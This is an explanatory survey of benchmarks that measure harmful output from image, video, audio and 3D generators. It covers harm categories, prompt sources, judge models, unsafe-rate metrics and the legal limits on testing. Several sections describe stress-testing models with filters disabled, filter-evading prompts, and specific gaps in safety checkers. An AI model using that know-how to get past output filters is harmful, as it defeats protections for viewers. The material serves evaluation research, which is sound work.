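# Benchmarks for Harmful Output from Image, Video, Audio and 3D Generators

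## What these benchmarks test and how they work

A safety benchmark for a generative AI model is a fixed set of test inputs and a rule for scoring the model's outputs. Researchers run every input through the model, judge whether each output is harmful, and report the rate of harmful outputs. They can then compare different models, or the same model before and after a safety measure. Most of these benchmarks test models that produce text. A smaller group tests systems that produce images, video, audio or 3D shapes. Inputs for these systems may be written prompts, reference images, or both.

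A benchmark's design starts with the kind of harm it tests for. One kind is harm from exposure, which happens when people see or hear an output. For example, a realistic picture of a mutilated body can distress viewers. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023) introduced I2P, an early benchmark for this kind of harm that other researchers still use. Its 4,703 prompts for image generators cover content that "if viewed directly, might be offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety".

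Harm from use comes from what somebody does with an output. A 3D file of a weapon part may look like an ordinary bracket on screen, and the danger begins when somebody prints it. *On the Generation and Mitigation of Harmful Geometry in Image-to-3D Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well current generators reproduce such shapes. Flat images can also cause harm through use, so the paper's contrast between this physical risk and the "perceptual" risk of unsafe flat images is a little too neat. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 669 requests for flat images that are harmful because of what they enable, such as diagrams that make a dangerous procedure easier to follow and fabricated records that support a false claim. A forged bank record is not upsetting to look at, so a judge that checks only for gore and nudity will let it through.

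### How the generators work

Most current image generators are diffusion models. The process starts from random noise. At each step a neural network estimates which part of the current values is noise, and the program subtracts a small portion of that estimate. After many such steps (about 50 is usual, according to Schramowski and colleagues) a clean picture remains. The prompt acts at every step. In the common method, classifier-free guidance, the network makes one noise estimate with the prompt and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

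$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z) + s\,(\epsilon(z, c) - \epsilon(z))$

Here $z$ is the noisy image, $c$ is the encoded prompt and $s$ sets how strongly the prompt influences the image. Each run starts from new random noise, so the same prompt gives a different image every time. Many benchmarks therefore use several images per prompt.

Working on every pixel is slow, so latent diffusion models remove the noise from a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and a decoder expands the finished latent into pixels (*Quality-Aware Modulation for Diffusion Transformers*, 2026). Autoregressive models, an older rival approach, build a picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from those before it. Video generators adapt these image methods to handle motion and keep frames consistent (*Image Generation Models*, 2026). Sound generators work much like image generators. In the usual design,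 a diffusion model turns a text description into latents and a decoder turns the latents into a waveform (*SemanticVocoder*, 2026).

3D generators vary more. Early text-to-3D systems optimised a new object from scratch for each prompt, using an image generator as a guide, and took from several minutes to hours per object. According to *GT23D-Bench* (Cai, Su and colleagues, 2024), the field has since moved to models that produce an object in a single pass, either directly in 3D or by first generating pictures of it from several sides.

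An image-to-3D model starts from one or a few pictures. Liu and colleagues describe two main parts in recent models. A geometry encoder defines a compact code for shapes, and a transformer network, using a method closely related to diffusion, turns noise into such a code, guided by the input picture. The system then decodes this code into a full shape. A single photograph shows only one side of an object, so the model has to fill in the rest from what it learned in training. The input picture therefore doesn't reliably show how dangerous the output is, and a benchmark has to examine the shape itself.

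### The forms of 3D content

Image generators all output grids of pixels, but 3D generators represent their output in different ways, so a judge that can process one representation may be unable to process another.

A mesh describes a surface as a net of small flat polygons, listing their corner points, edges and faces. Animation, games and physics simulation rely on meshes (Schockaert, Laga and colleagues, 2026, *Recent Advances and Trends in Learning-based 3D Representations*), as does 3D printing software. Voxels are small cubes in a regular grid, the 3D counterpart of pixels. A point cloud is an unordered set of positions in space, such as a laser scanner produces. It has no faces, so the file doesn't show whether a gap between two points is a hole or a place where the scanner took no sample.

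Radiance fields and Gaussian splats are mainly for making images. A radiance field is a function, usually a neural network, that takes a position and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. A program makes an image by querying the field along each line of sight from the camera and blending the results. Gaussian splats replace the network with a large collection of soft, stretched blobs. According to the survey *Reconstructing 4D Spatial Intelligence* (2025), each blob has a position, a shape, an opacity and a colour that can change with the viewing angle. A scene in either form can look realistic without containing a solid surface that a 3D printer could follow.

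Algorithms can convert one 3D form into another, so the differences between forms are not a firm barrier to misuse. They do affect what a benchmark can show, because a test that uses only pictures of splats shows how a scene looks but much less about whether the object would hold together.

### A benchmark from start to finish

Zhu and colleagues first defined the harms to test by crossing five ways an image can assist harm, such as fabricating evidence or imitating an app's interface, with ten risk domains, such as financial fraud and medical misguidance. A group of language-model agents then drafted 750 candidate requests, and human reviewers made the final decision on which to include. The team tested eleven image generators on the remaining 669.

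A judge decides whether an output is harmful. It may be a classifier, a human rater or a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. Zhu and colleagues used three vision-language models and averaged their scores. Each model gave every image two scores from 1 to 5, one for how fully it realised the requested harm and one for how usable it would be for that purpose. The first score averaged 4.46 across generators. Human raters also scored 300 of the images, and their rankings closely matched the automatic ones, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.94 (1 would mean an identical order). The models were given the harm each prompt aimed at, which helps them detect it but may also bias them towards finding it. The scores describe how useful an image appears to be, since nobody tried to deceive a real victim with one.

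Benchmarks also differ in whether they test models with safety filters on. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) reports a test of seven models with every external safety filter disabled. Each model generated ten images for each of 1,184 prompts, for a total of 82,880 images. The results describe how the models behave without those filters. A commercial service that runs the same model behind prompt and output filters could score much better, and comparing the two scores would be of little use for judging the models themselves.

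### Turning the output into something a judge can read

Before an output can be judged, it may have to be converted into a form the judge accepts. Text benchmarks hardly need this step because the judge reads the same text the language model wrote. Images need little conversion, since a vision-language model accepts an image file almost as it stands. With video, the judge may receive only a sample of the frames. With speech, a judge that reads text needs a transcript, which omits the tone of voice.

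For 3D, this step can decide the result. Some classifiers read meshes or point clouds directly, but vision-language models, which have the broad knowledge needed to recognise many kinds of harm, need images as input. The researchers therefore place virtual cameras around the object and save rendered views, which are flat images from single camera positions. They choose how many views to render and from where. Cai and colleagues, whose benchmark measures quality and not safety, rendered each object in their dataset from 64 positions but had a model write its captions from three. Liu and colleagues compared renders from 18 viewpoints with the input picture. Their judges then saw a collage containing the best match and three rotations of it, mostly coloured by the direction the surface faces, so that dents and edges stood out regardless of the object's own colours.

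Each of these choices loses information. A side view can hide an important hole, a detailed surface pattern can disguise a simple shape, and images taken from outside cannot show an internal cavity. Cai and colleagues make a related criticism, that quality scores based on the similarity between rendered images and text capture overall appearance but largely miss the geometry.

The benchmark also needs a rule for combining views. If a harmful detail is visible in only one of 18 views, averaging gives a score of 1/18, about 6%, and the object looks nearly harmless. Flagging the object if any view looks harmful will catch the detail, but it also produces more false alarms. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless views would wrongly flag about 17% of harmless objects ($1 - 0.99^{18}$) if its mistakes on different views were independent. Because neighbouring views look alike, the true figure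 would be lower, though probably still well above 1%. Dropping the any-view rule is also risky, because when a program edits a 3D scene through pictures of it, harmful content from one edited view can spread to other viewpoints and become a lasting part of the scene, as *3DEditSafe* (2026) describes.

### The rates

The unsafe rate is the share of outputs that the judge labels harmful. Many papers call it the attack success rate, even when there is no attack in the ordinary sense, and *PromptSafe* (2025) calls it the "Unsafe Ratio".

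Whatever the metric is called, its meaning depends on what it is a share of. For example, if a generator makes 10 images for each of 100 prompts and the judge flags 120 of the 1,000 images, the unsafe rate per image is 12%. If 40 of the prompts produced at least one flagged image, the rate per prompt is 40%. The per-image rate measures how often a single attempt goes wrong, and the per-prompt rate measures how often a user who keeps trying will get something harmful within ten attempts.

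Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, write the two rates out. With $N$ prompts, $K$ images per prompt, and $b_{i,k}$ equal to 1 if image $k$ of prompt $i$ is unsafe and 0 otherwise,

$R_{\text{image}} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i}\sum_{k} b_{i,k}$ and $R_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\max_{k} b_{i,k}$.

When the image generator FLUX.1 Dev made ten images for each I2P prompt, 24.74% of the images were unsafe, and 53.97% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe image. If each image had the same independent 24.74% chance of being unsafe, about 94% of prompts would have produced at least one, so the unsafe images must cluster on certain prompts. The rate per prompt also rises with the number of images per prompt, $K$, so a rate from ten images per prompt is not comparable with a rate from one.

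Refusals also complicate the count. Zhu and colleagues calculated the refusal rate over all prompts but scored harm only in the images that the generators produced, so the two figures need to be read together. GPT Image 2 refused 5.38% of requests, more than any other model they tested, but the images it did make had the highest score for realised harm, 4.93 out of 5.

The share of images counted as unsafe also depends on how severe an image must be to qualify. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) had people grade images as safe, mild, moderate or extreme, and counted all but the safe ones as unsafe. For their sexually explicit prompts, 47.6% of the images were unsafe. If mild images are counted as safe, the figure falls to 38.4%.

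All of this assumes the judge is right, but judges make mistakes. Recall is the share of harmful items that a judge or filter flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Neither means much without the other. When Zhu and colleagues tested existing safety filters on 500 harmful images and 200 harmless ones, the filter LlavaGuard flagged none of the harmless images, but it also flagged only 1.6% of the harmful ones.

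The safer a generator is, the more its benchmark score reflects the judge's errors. Suppose a judge flags 80% of harmful images and 5% of harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 images are harmful, it flags 80 harmful images and 45 harmless ones, so the benchmark reports a harmful rate of 12.5% when the true rate is 10%, which is a tolerable error. If only 10 are harmful, it flags 8 harmful images and about 50 harmless ones, so the benchmark reports nearly 6% when the true rate is 1%. Schramowski and colleagues had this problem in 2023. Their strongest safety setting reduced Stable Diffusion's unsafe rate from 39% to 9%, but they put their automatic judge's false-positive rate at roughly 9% too, so much of what remained may have been false alarms.

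F1 combines two kinds of error in one number. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall: $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. In the example with 100 harmful images, precision is 80/125, or 64%, and F1 is 0.71. With 10 harmful images, F1 drops to roughly 0.24, although the judge has not changed. An F1 score therefore depends on the mix of harmful and harmless items as much as on the judge.

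Researchers usually check a judge's accuracy by comparing it with people, but people disagree with each other. Raw agreement overstates their consistency, because if nearly every image is harmless, two raters who tick "safe" without looking will agree nearly every time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, so raters who agree on 90% of pairs where chance alone would give 80% score 0.5. Eight raters labelled 1,500 images for Giakoumoglou and colleagues, and their kappa was 0.85 for violence and 0.61 for hate speech, which depends more on context and coded symbols. All eight had a Greek cultural background, and a more mixed group might well have agreed less.

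For graded scores, such as 1 to 5, some researchers instead report an intraclass correlation, which compares how much the items differ from one another with how much the raters differ on the same item. It can be low even with careful raters if the items are all of similar quality. Liu and colleagues give this as part of the reason for the weaker agreement on one of their two sets of shapes.

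## Choosing the harms and writing the test inputs

A benchmark can only count the harms it lists, and image benchmarks categorize harm differently. *Unsafe Diffusion* (2023) sorts unsafe images into five categories, which later researchers have repeatedly reused. I2P, the prompt set from Schramowski and colleagues, has seven categories. *T2ISafety* (2025), by Li, Shi and colleagues, uses a hierarchy of 3 domains, 12 tasks and 44 categories. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2026), by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, uses 6 categories and 14 subcategories.

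| Benchmark | What it counts as harmful | No category of its own for |
|---|---|---|
| *Unsafe Diffusion* | Sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful and political images | Self-harm, crime, privacy, copyright, bias |
| I2P | Hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images, illegal activity | Politics, privacy, copyright, bias |
| *T2ISafety* | Toxicity (sexual content, hate, humiliation, violence, illegal activity, disturbing content); privacy (public figures, identity documents, intellectual property); fairness (gender, age, race) | Deepfakes and other misinformation |
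| *T2I-RiskyPrompt* | Pornography, violence, disturbing content, illegal activities, copyright infringement, political sensitivity | Hate, harassment, self-harm, identity documents, bias |

Oddly, the newest of the four has no category for hate. Li and colleagues acknowledge the gap in their scheme and say they plan to cover deepfakes in later work.

*T2ISafety* divides harm less finely than its count of 44 categories suggests. Eleven of the 44 are demographic groups, such as "elderly" and "Latino", used to measure bias, so only 33 describe harmful content. Five of those 33 are kinds of identity document, such as civic cards and membership cards. The evaluation set has only 50 prompts for all five, compared with about 300 for each of the other privacy and toxicity tasks, so a score for any one kind of document would be based on about ten prompts.

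The lists overlap partly because they draw on the same documents. Li and colleagues used recent regulations and the user policies of five providers. Zhang and colleagues used the policies of four image generators and three technology companies, and DALL-E, Midjourney and Google appear in both groups. Agreement between the lists is therefore weak evidence that they cover the right harms. Company policies also mix harm to people with trouble for the company. Zhang and colleagues say they include copyright because it creates legal liability for firms, and political content because it provokes controversy. Their benchmark counts both gore and a recognisable character from a Disney film as failures.

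In many categories, what counts as harmful also depends on the viewer. Schramowski and colleagues give the example of a professional artist and a four-year-old child, who need different limits. One sample prompt in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* describes a samurai beheading an enemy, and annotators marked the image as risky because it shows a recognisable sword and explicit combat. Many history paintings would fail by the same standard. Another sample is a surreal portrait of Donald Trump. Caricatures of politicians are ordinary comment in some countries and grounds for prosecution in others, so whether such an image counts as a failure may depend on the market. *T2ISafety* classifies pictures of politicians and celebrities under privacy, with examples including a prompt for Michael Jackson singing in the dark, so a generator that cannot draw anyone famous could get a perfect score on this task.

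The labelling rules differ too. Li and colleagues told the *T2ISafety* annotators to pick the predominant harm when an image contained several kinds. *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, by Zhang and colleagues, allows several labels on one prompt. A violent sexual image therefore counts once in the first benchmark and can count twice in the second, so comparing their category scores is risky.

Nearly all of these categories concern harm from exposure. "Illegal activity" mostly covers pictures of crimes, such as a masked man looting a jewellery shop, and it is hard to say whom such pictures harm. The categories for counterfeiting and identity documents come closer to covering harm from use. None of the four schemes has a category for objects that are dangerous because of their shape.

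Bias works differently from the other harms, because no single image shows it. To measure it, *T2ISafety* uses harmless prompts of the form "a person who is" or "a person who has" followed by a trait, an activity or an illness. A judge labels the people in the images by gender, age and race, and the benchmark compares the resulting shares with an even split:

$D = 1 - \frac{H(P)}{\log n}$, where $H(P) = -\sum_{x} P(x)\log P(x)$.

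Here $n$ is the number of groups, $P(x)$ is the share of images showing group $x$, and $H$ is the entropy, which is largest when all shares are equal. An even split scores 0, and a generator that draws only one group scores 1. With two genders, an 80/20 split scores about 0.28. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.002 for gender and 0.286 for race. The researchers chose the even split as their norm. No country's population is divided equally among Asian, Indian, Caucasian, Latino and African people, so a generator that accurately drew any real population would still count as biased.

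### Where the prompts come from

Most image benchmarks draw at least some of their prompts from real users. The I2P prompts come from Lexica, a website that hosts Stable Diffusion images and their prompts. *Unsafe Diffusion* searched the same site with 66 keywords covering its five categories and had 404 prompts left after removing duplicates. Li and colleagues gathered prompts from five large public collections, one of them made up of prompts for video generators, and added some that people wrote for the purpose. After filtering, they had about 70,000 prompts. They set aside 2,669 for evaluating generators and used others to produce images for training their judge.

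Real prompts show what people ask for, but they also reflect the habits of the users who wrote them. Prompts collected from Lexica, for example, reflect what people typed into early versions of Stable Diffusion. The method for selecting prompts also matters, since a keyword search misses harmful requests that contain no alarming words. Li and colleagues had three language models label the prompts and accepted a category only when all three agreed. The labels matched human ones about 94% of the time on a sample, but requiring unanimity presumably excludes many ambiguous prompts, on which generators might differ most.

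*Unsafe Diffusion* also used 500 posts from 4chan, an anonymous message board known for abusive content, as prompts, though they weren't written for that purpose. According to *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, which reuses the posts, *Unsafe Diffusion* first used an automatic scorer to find toxic posts, then kept those with the sentence structure of image captions. It then generated an image from each remaining post and kept the 500 posts whose images best matched the text. Many of these posts are still insults or complaints that don't describe a scene.

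Templates give more control because only part of the prompt changes. *Unsafe Diffusion* uses a fixed sentence that asks for a detailed, photorealistic painting of a person, and fills a gap in it with 30 different phrases. Every prompt states its harm plainly. But 30 prompts make a small sample. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* reports that Janus, one of the models it tested, had an average unsafe rate of 18.3% on a Chinese version of these prompts, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points between prompts. The standard error is then about 3.3 points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 12% to 25%. Another model, VILA-U, scored 24.3% on the same prompts, and the sample is too small to tell which of the two has the higher unsafe rate.

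Researchers also write or rewrite prompts by hand. The same study expanded the 30 template prompts into full, complex sentences while keeping the subject and action of each. This work is careful but slow, and the prompts reflect what a few people thought of.

Language models can produce prompts far faster. For copyright, Zhang and colleagues collected infringing images from the web and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write prompts describing them. For crimes, GPT-4o listed objects and details associated with each offence, then wrote prompts from random combinations of them. For pornography, violence and disturbing content, the team reused existing datasets. GPT-4o then rewrote all 12,251 prompts in a consistent style, including the ones people had written.

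The rewriting affects perplexity, one of the measures Zhang and colleagues use to compare datasets. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 86 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 86 equally likely ones. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* scores 86, while I2P, *Unsafe Diffusion* and *T2ISafety* all score above 2,500, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the older prompts are unclear. Another explanation is that users of image generators often write strings of tags, which are hard for a language model to predict but which an image generator may follow well. Prose written by a language model is also bound to be predictable to one. The low score shows that the prompts are fluent, which makes them useful for testing whether a generator will carry out a clear request, but less useful for finding out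 how it responds to what real users type.

Some benchmarks also include inputs written to evade filters, and results on these depend on the particular filter as much as on the generator.

### When the prompt and the image don't match

An alarming prompt often produces a harmless image. When Zhang and colleagues ran several datasets through one common test, the share of images that were harmful was 32.0% for I2P, 45.5% for *Unsafe Diffusion*, 51.2% for *T2ISafety* and 74.1% for their own prompts. The rate also varies with the kind of harm. In *PromptSafe*, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced unsafe images for 72.64% of the sexual test prompts but only 18.91% of the disturbing ones.

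One reason may be that developers suppressed one kind of content and left the rest. PixArt-alpha, an open image generator, made a risky image for only 20.8% of the explicit pornography prompts in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, but for 92.8% of the prompts about weapons and conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that its sexual outputs often failed to match the explicit wording of the prompts, and concluded that PixArt probably has a restriction built into its parameters.

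Some harms in a text prompt also often fail to appear in the image. A prompt may contain a slur while the scene it describes is just a person in a street. This may be why most generators look so safe on hate in *T2ISafety*, where Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave safe images for 96.9% of hate prompts. But another table in the same paper gives 54.3% for the same model, a discrepancy so large that the hate scores are hard to use.

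The opposite mismatch, in which a harmless-looking prompt produces a harmful image, is more worrying because the user has no warning. Schramowski and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion the name of a nationality followed by the word "body", for 50 countries, and made 100 images for each. An automatic detector for exposed genitals flagged 35% of the images on average, and over 75% for Japan. The training data may explain the difference. Of the 100 training images closest to the phrase "japanese body", 90% showed explicit nudity, against an average of 22% across the 50 countries. A keyword search would not flag these prompts, so a benchmark that selects prompts by their wording will tend to miss the problem. The harm also falls on some groups far more than others, which an average over all prompts would hide.

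Researchers can check in advance whether prompts reliably produce harmful images. Zhang and colleagues removed prompts that were too similar to others, had GPT-4o assign categories, and checked those categories by hand. They then ran the prompts through two generators, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. People examined the images and discarded every prompt whose images lacked the intended harmful element, which left 6,432 of the original 12,251 prompts. For each remaining prompt, they recorded which visible details made the image risky.

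This check matters most for testing safety measures, because a safety measure would otherwise get credit for preventing harmful images that the generator would not have produced even without it. But because the researchers discarded requests that failed, the scores no longer estimate how often an alarming request succeeds.

Prompt selection also complicates comparisons between generators. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models, including the two they had used to select the prompts, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. They made two images per prompt and counted a prompt as successful if either image was risky. Stable Diffusion 3 had the highest success rate, at 92.3%, and FLUX scored 88.9%. Prompts chosen because they worked on these two models will naturally work on them again. But this can't explain the whole pattern, because HiDream and Janus Pro, which weren't used in the selection, scored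 90.3% and 88.8%, while the older Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 79.0%. The researchers' conclusion that more capable generators carry more risk is plausible, at least when prompts go directly to the model.

Papers also use different parts of the same prompt set, so two results reported on I2P may come from quite different tests. *PromptSafe* describes its test prompts as coming from I2P but sorts them into four categories, one of which, political, is not among I2P's original seven. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* uses 220 I2P prompts, drawn at random from those whose original image a filter had flagged.

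### Harmless prompts as a control

Zhang and colleagues also tested filters on their prompts, using Stable Diffusion 1.4. A keyword filter cut the share of successful prompts from 79.0% to 11.9%, and a combination of four filters cut it to 8.9%. The team had written the keyword list for the same categories as the prompts, which helps explain why such a simple filter did so well. More seriously, the comparison used only risky prompts, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 0%, the best possible result.

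A benchmark therefore needs harmless inputs as well, usually captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. *PromptSafe* reports the CLIP similarity between COCO captions and the images generated from them, with and without its safety method. The method lowered the similarity only slightly, from 26.56 to 26.30, while one of the stronger settings of the method from Schramowski and colleagues lowered it to 24.79. This comparison is a reasonable check on whether a safety method spoils ordinary pictures, but it is a poor test of over-refusal, because a caption about a dog on a beach contains nothing that a filter might mistake for harmful.

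Over-refusal sets contain harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as an anatomical drawing for students or a child with a water pistol. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a large over-refusal set for image generators, with 4,600 harmless prompts in nine categories. It also has 1,785 harmful prompts, so a generator cannot score well by fulfilling every request. Language models wrote the prompts, so like other model-written sets, *OVERT* is limited to what a model produces when asked for a borderline request.

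Pairs of prompts allow a tighter comparison. *PromptSafe* has 572 pairs, each with an unsafe prompt and a language model's safe rewrite of it. The researchers kept a rewrite only if it stayed close in meaning to the original and an image checker passed the resulting picture. They built the pairs for training, but the same design would suit a test of over-refusal. If a filter blocks both prompts in a pair, it is probably reacting to the topic rather than the harm.

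### Testing with the filters off

Whether researchers test a generator with its filters on or off can change the result more than the choice of model does.

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, from March 2026, compared two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its faster Turbo version, with five multimodal language models, which handle both text and images and can generate images. The five were Bagel, Janus, Janus Pro, TokenFlow and VILA-U. The 1,184 prompts came from the sources described above: 404 from Lexica, 500 from 4chan, 220 from I2P, the 30 template prompts and, judging by the total, the 30 longer rewrites. An automatic classifier labelled the 82,880 unfiltered images.

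The multimodal models generally produced more unsafe images. The researchers then repeated the analysis with an external image filter in place, counting every blocked image as safe. These are the average unsafe rates for four of the models on the longer template prompts:

| Model | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 28.0% | 19.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 20.0% | 15.0% |
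| TokenFlow | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Janus Pro | 61.3% | 44.3% |

The filter helped three of the four models but left many unsafe images. TokenFlow did not improve at all. According to the study, TokenFlow cannot produce explicit sexual images, so a filter aimed mainly at nudity probably had little to catch. A filter's value therefore depends on the kinds of unsafe images a model tends to produce.

A complete service can score very differently from a bare model. OpenAI offers DALL-E 2 only through an interface with built-in filters, which the researchers could not switch off. On the longer template prompts, its unsafe rate was 1.0%, compared with 35.0% for FLUX.1-schnell under the same classifier. The DALL-E 2 rate includes every request that the service refused to process.

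The comparison between multimodal and diffusion models is also less clear than the paper suggests. The researchers say that multimodal models still score consistently higher with the filter on, but on the original template prompts Bagel, a multimodal model, scored 26.7% and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored 27.7%. With a second classifier as the judge, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored 38.3% on the longer template prompts, while Janus scored 31.3%. Under the same classifier, FLUX.1-schnell, another diffusion model, scored 49.0% on the original template prompts, higher than Janus and TokenFlow. Multimodal models probably tend to score higher among the models tested, but two versions of Stable Diffusion are weak evidence for a claim about diffusion models as a whole.

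The study also explains the gap. The diffusion models often produced garbled images for complicated prompts, with black patches, meaningless shapes or fragments of text. To measure this, the researchers wrote harmless versions of 50 of the 4chan prompts and had every model make ten images for each of the 100 prompts. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large garbled 80.0% of its images for the unsafe prompts and 75.5% for the harmless ones. Bagel, which had the highest rate of the multimodal models on the unsafe prompts, garbled 4.5% and 4.0%. Since the rates barely changed without the unsafe words, the garbling came from a failure to interpret the prompts rather than from a safety feature.

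The classifier labelled 99.4% of the garbled images from unsafe prompts as safe, which can make the reported unsafe rate far too low. If a share $d$ of the images is garbled and counts as safe, the reported rate is $u = (1-d)\,v$, where $v$ is the unsafe rate among the intact images. With 80% garbled, a reported rate of 10% means that half of the intact images were unsafe. The 50 prompts had unusually complex language, so the correction would be smaller on ordinary ones. Still, a benchmark that does not report garbled images separately will give a generator a better safety score when it fails to understand prompts, and a newer version that understands them will lose that advantage.

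The choice of language has a similar effect. When the researchers translated the longer template prompts into Chinese, both diffusion models scored zero because they produced damaged or unrelated pictures. VILA-U still produced unsafe images 24.3% of the time, compared with 46.0% on the English prompts even with the filter on. A score from English prompts is therefore weak evidence of a generator's safety for people who write in another language.

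### Images that testers may not make

Some images are illegal to make even for a safety test. Child sexual abuse material is the clearest case, and many countries criminalise synthetic images of it as well as photographs. In the United States, the federal definition of child pornography includes computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from those of a real minor, and a separate provision covers obscene drawings and other depictions. The law gives a defence to a person who has fewer than three such images and promptly destroys or reports them, but a benchmark may need thousands. In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to make an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child.

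None of the four schemes has a category for sexual material involving children. *T2ISafety* divides sexual content into sexual violence, pornography, harassment and sexual acts, while *T2I-RiskyPrompt* divides it into explicit and borderline pornography. A good score for sexual content on either benchmark is therefore no evidence that a generator would refuse to sexualise a child.

Researchers can also come close to breaking the law unintentionally. Collections of real prompts contain whatever users typed, and one sample prompt that Li and colleagues print under "sexual" is about young schoolgirls in a changing room. Anyone who runs a scraped collection through an unfiltered generator needs to remove prompts about minors first. This is more pressing in bulk generation, because a single overlooked prompt can produce ten images if the generator makes ten per prompt.

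In November 2025 the British government announced an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can produce this material. The proposal also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Authorised testing could supply the direct evidence that public benchmarks lack, but outside researchers would see only what the testers chose to publish.

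The European Union's AI rules will ban AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate imagery from 2 December 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The ban gives developers a stronger reason to find out what their systems can produce, but it does not in itself authorise anyone to produce the images in order to check.

Without authorisation, testers have to work indirectly. They can search the training data for known abuse images, using digital fingerprints from child-protection bodies. They can also test a prompt filter with no generator attached, so that no image is produced. This shows whether the filter would stop a request, but not what the model would have generated if the request had got through.

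## Scoring images

A judge, either a person or a program, decides which of a generator's images are harmful. People can label a few thousand images, but *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* alone produced more than 80,000, so most benchmarks rely on software. Older programs look for a short list of visual features, while newer ones are vision-language models that apply a written policy. Their results differ often enough that changing the judge can double a generator's measured unsafe rate.

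### How each judge works

NudeNet is an object detector that draws boxes around body parts, labels each box by part and by whether the part is exposed, and attaches a confidence score. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shin, Na and colleagues, 2025) counts an image as safe if NudeNet finds no nudity in it. This rule counts a Renaissance nude as unsafe, but it counts images of a severed head or a sex act under a blanket as safe. NudeNet is therefore useful only for detecting nudity.

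Q16 covers more kinds of harm. It is named after question 16 of a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets, which asks about the same offensive or upsetting content that I2P covers. Q16 uses CLIP, a model that converts images and text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that an image and a matching description are close together. Q16's developers tuned one embedding for acceptable content and one for inappropriate content, using photographs that people had rated on moral grounds. Q16 assigns each new image to the closer of the two, so it doesn't give a category of harm or a reason. According to *T2ISafety*, judges of this type often misread context and miss harmful images. Schramowski and colleagues found that Q16 also flags some unobjectionable images.

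The safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP. It compares the embedding of each finished image with stored embeddings for a fixed list of concepts, nearly all of them sexual, and replaces the image with a black one if any similarity is above a threshold. In *Beyond the Safety Tax*, Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that on the I2P prompts the checker cut the unsafe rate from 23% to 8% for sexual prompts, but only from 32% to 28% for violent ones and from 23% to 22% for illegal activity. If a benchmark used the checker to score images, it would also miss most of the unsafe images in those last two categories.

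LlavaGuard is a vision-language model further trained on labelled images. It takes a written policy and an image and outputs "safe" or "unsafe" with a category. Its standard policy has nine categories, from hate to disasters. *T2ISafety* has its own judge, ImageGuard, built on the open model InternLM-XComposer2. The team collected 68,000 images from generators and the web. Two annotators labelled each image independently, and a third voted when they disagreed. The team also added a module that links the words of the instruction to the relevant parts of the image. This module has no influence at the start of training and gains it gradually, to avoid disrupting what the model has already learned.

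According to *T2ISafety*, ImageGuard catches risks that GPT models miss. But ImageGuard's training data came from the same pool of annotators, definitions and generators as many of its test images, which gives it an advantage over models trained on other data. A trained judge also detects only the kinds of harm its policy covers. LlavaGuard flagged 1.6% of the harmful images in the test by Zhu and colleagues, which were harmful because of what they enabled rather than how they looked.

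A general vision-language model needs no extra training to score images, so a researcher can describe a new kind of harm in the prompt and start scoring the same day. The model can also read text inside the picture, which matters for forged documents and slogans. But its scores depend on how the researcher words the prompt. If a company owns the model, the company can also update or withdraw it, and then nobody can reproduce the old scores.

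Human raters are the reference for all of these, but they need rules too. Giakoumoglou and colleagues told their raters to consider both how graphic an image was and whether it seemed meant to promote the harm. Intent is often hard to judge from a picture. For example, the raters disagreed about an image of a rally with British flags, which some saw as hateful and others did not. At least four people rated each image, and the researchers averaged the ratings, which reduces the effect of individual quirks but not of a bias that the whole group shares.

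### From verdicts to a score

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, write the unsafe rate in a form that shows everything it depends on:

$q_G(\theta; \pi) = \Pr_{t \sim \pi,\; y \sim f_\theta(\cdot \mid t)}\,[\,G(y) = 1\,]$

Here $\theta$ is the generator, $\pi$ is the collection of prompts, $t$ is one prompt from it, $y$ is an image made from that prompt, and $G$ is the judge, which returns 1 for "unsafe". Researchers estimate this probability as the share of generated images that $G$ labels unsafe. Two published rates are comparable only if $\pi$ and $G$ are the same, and even then they may not be. Schramowski and colleagues, using Q16 and NudeNet, reported that 39% of Stable Diffusion's images on I2P were unsafe. Meng and colleagues also used I2P with both classifiers and got 27%. Different software versions, thresholds or selections of prompts could each produce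 such a gap.

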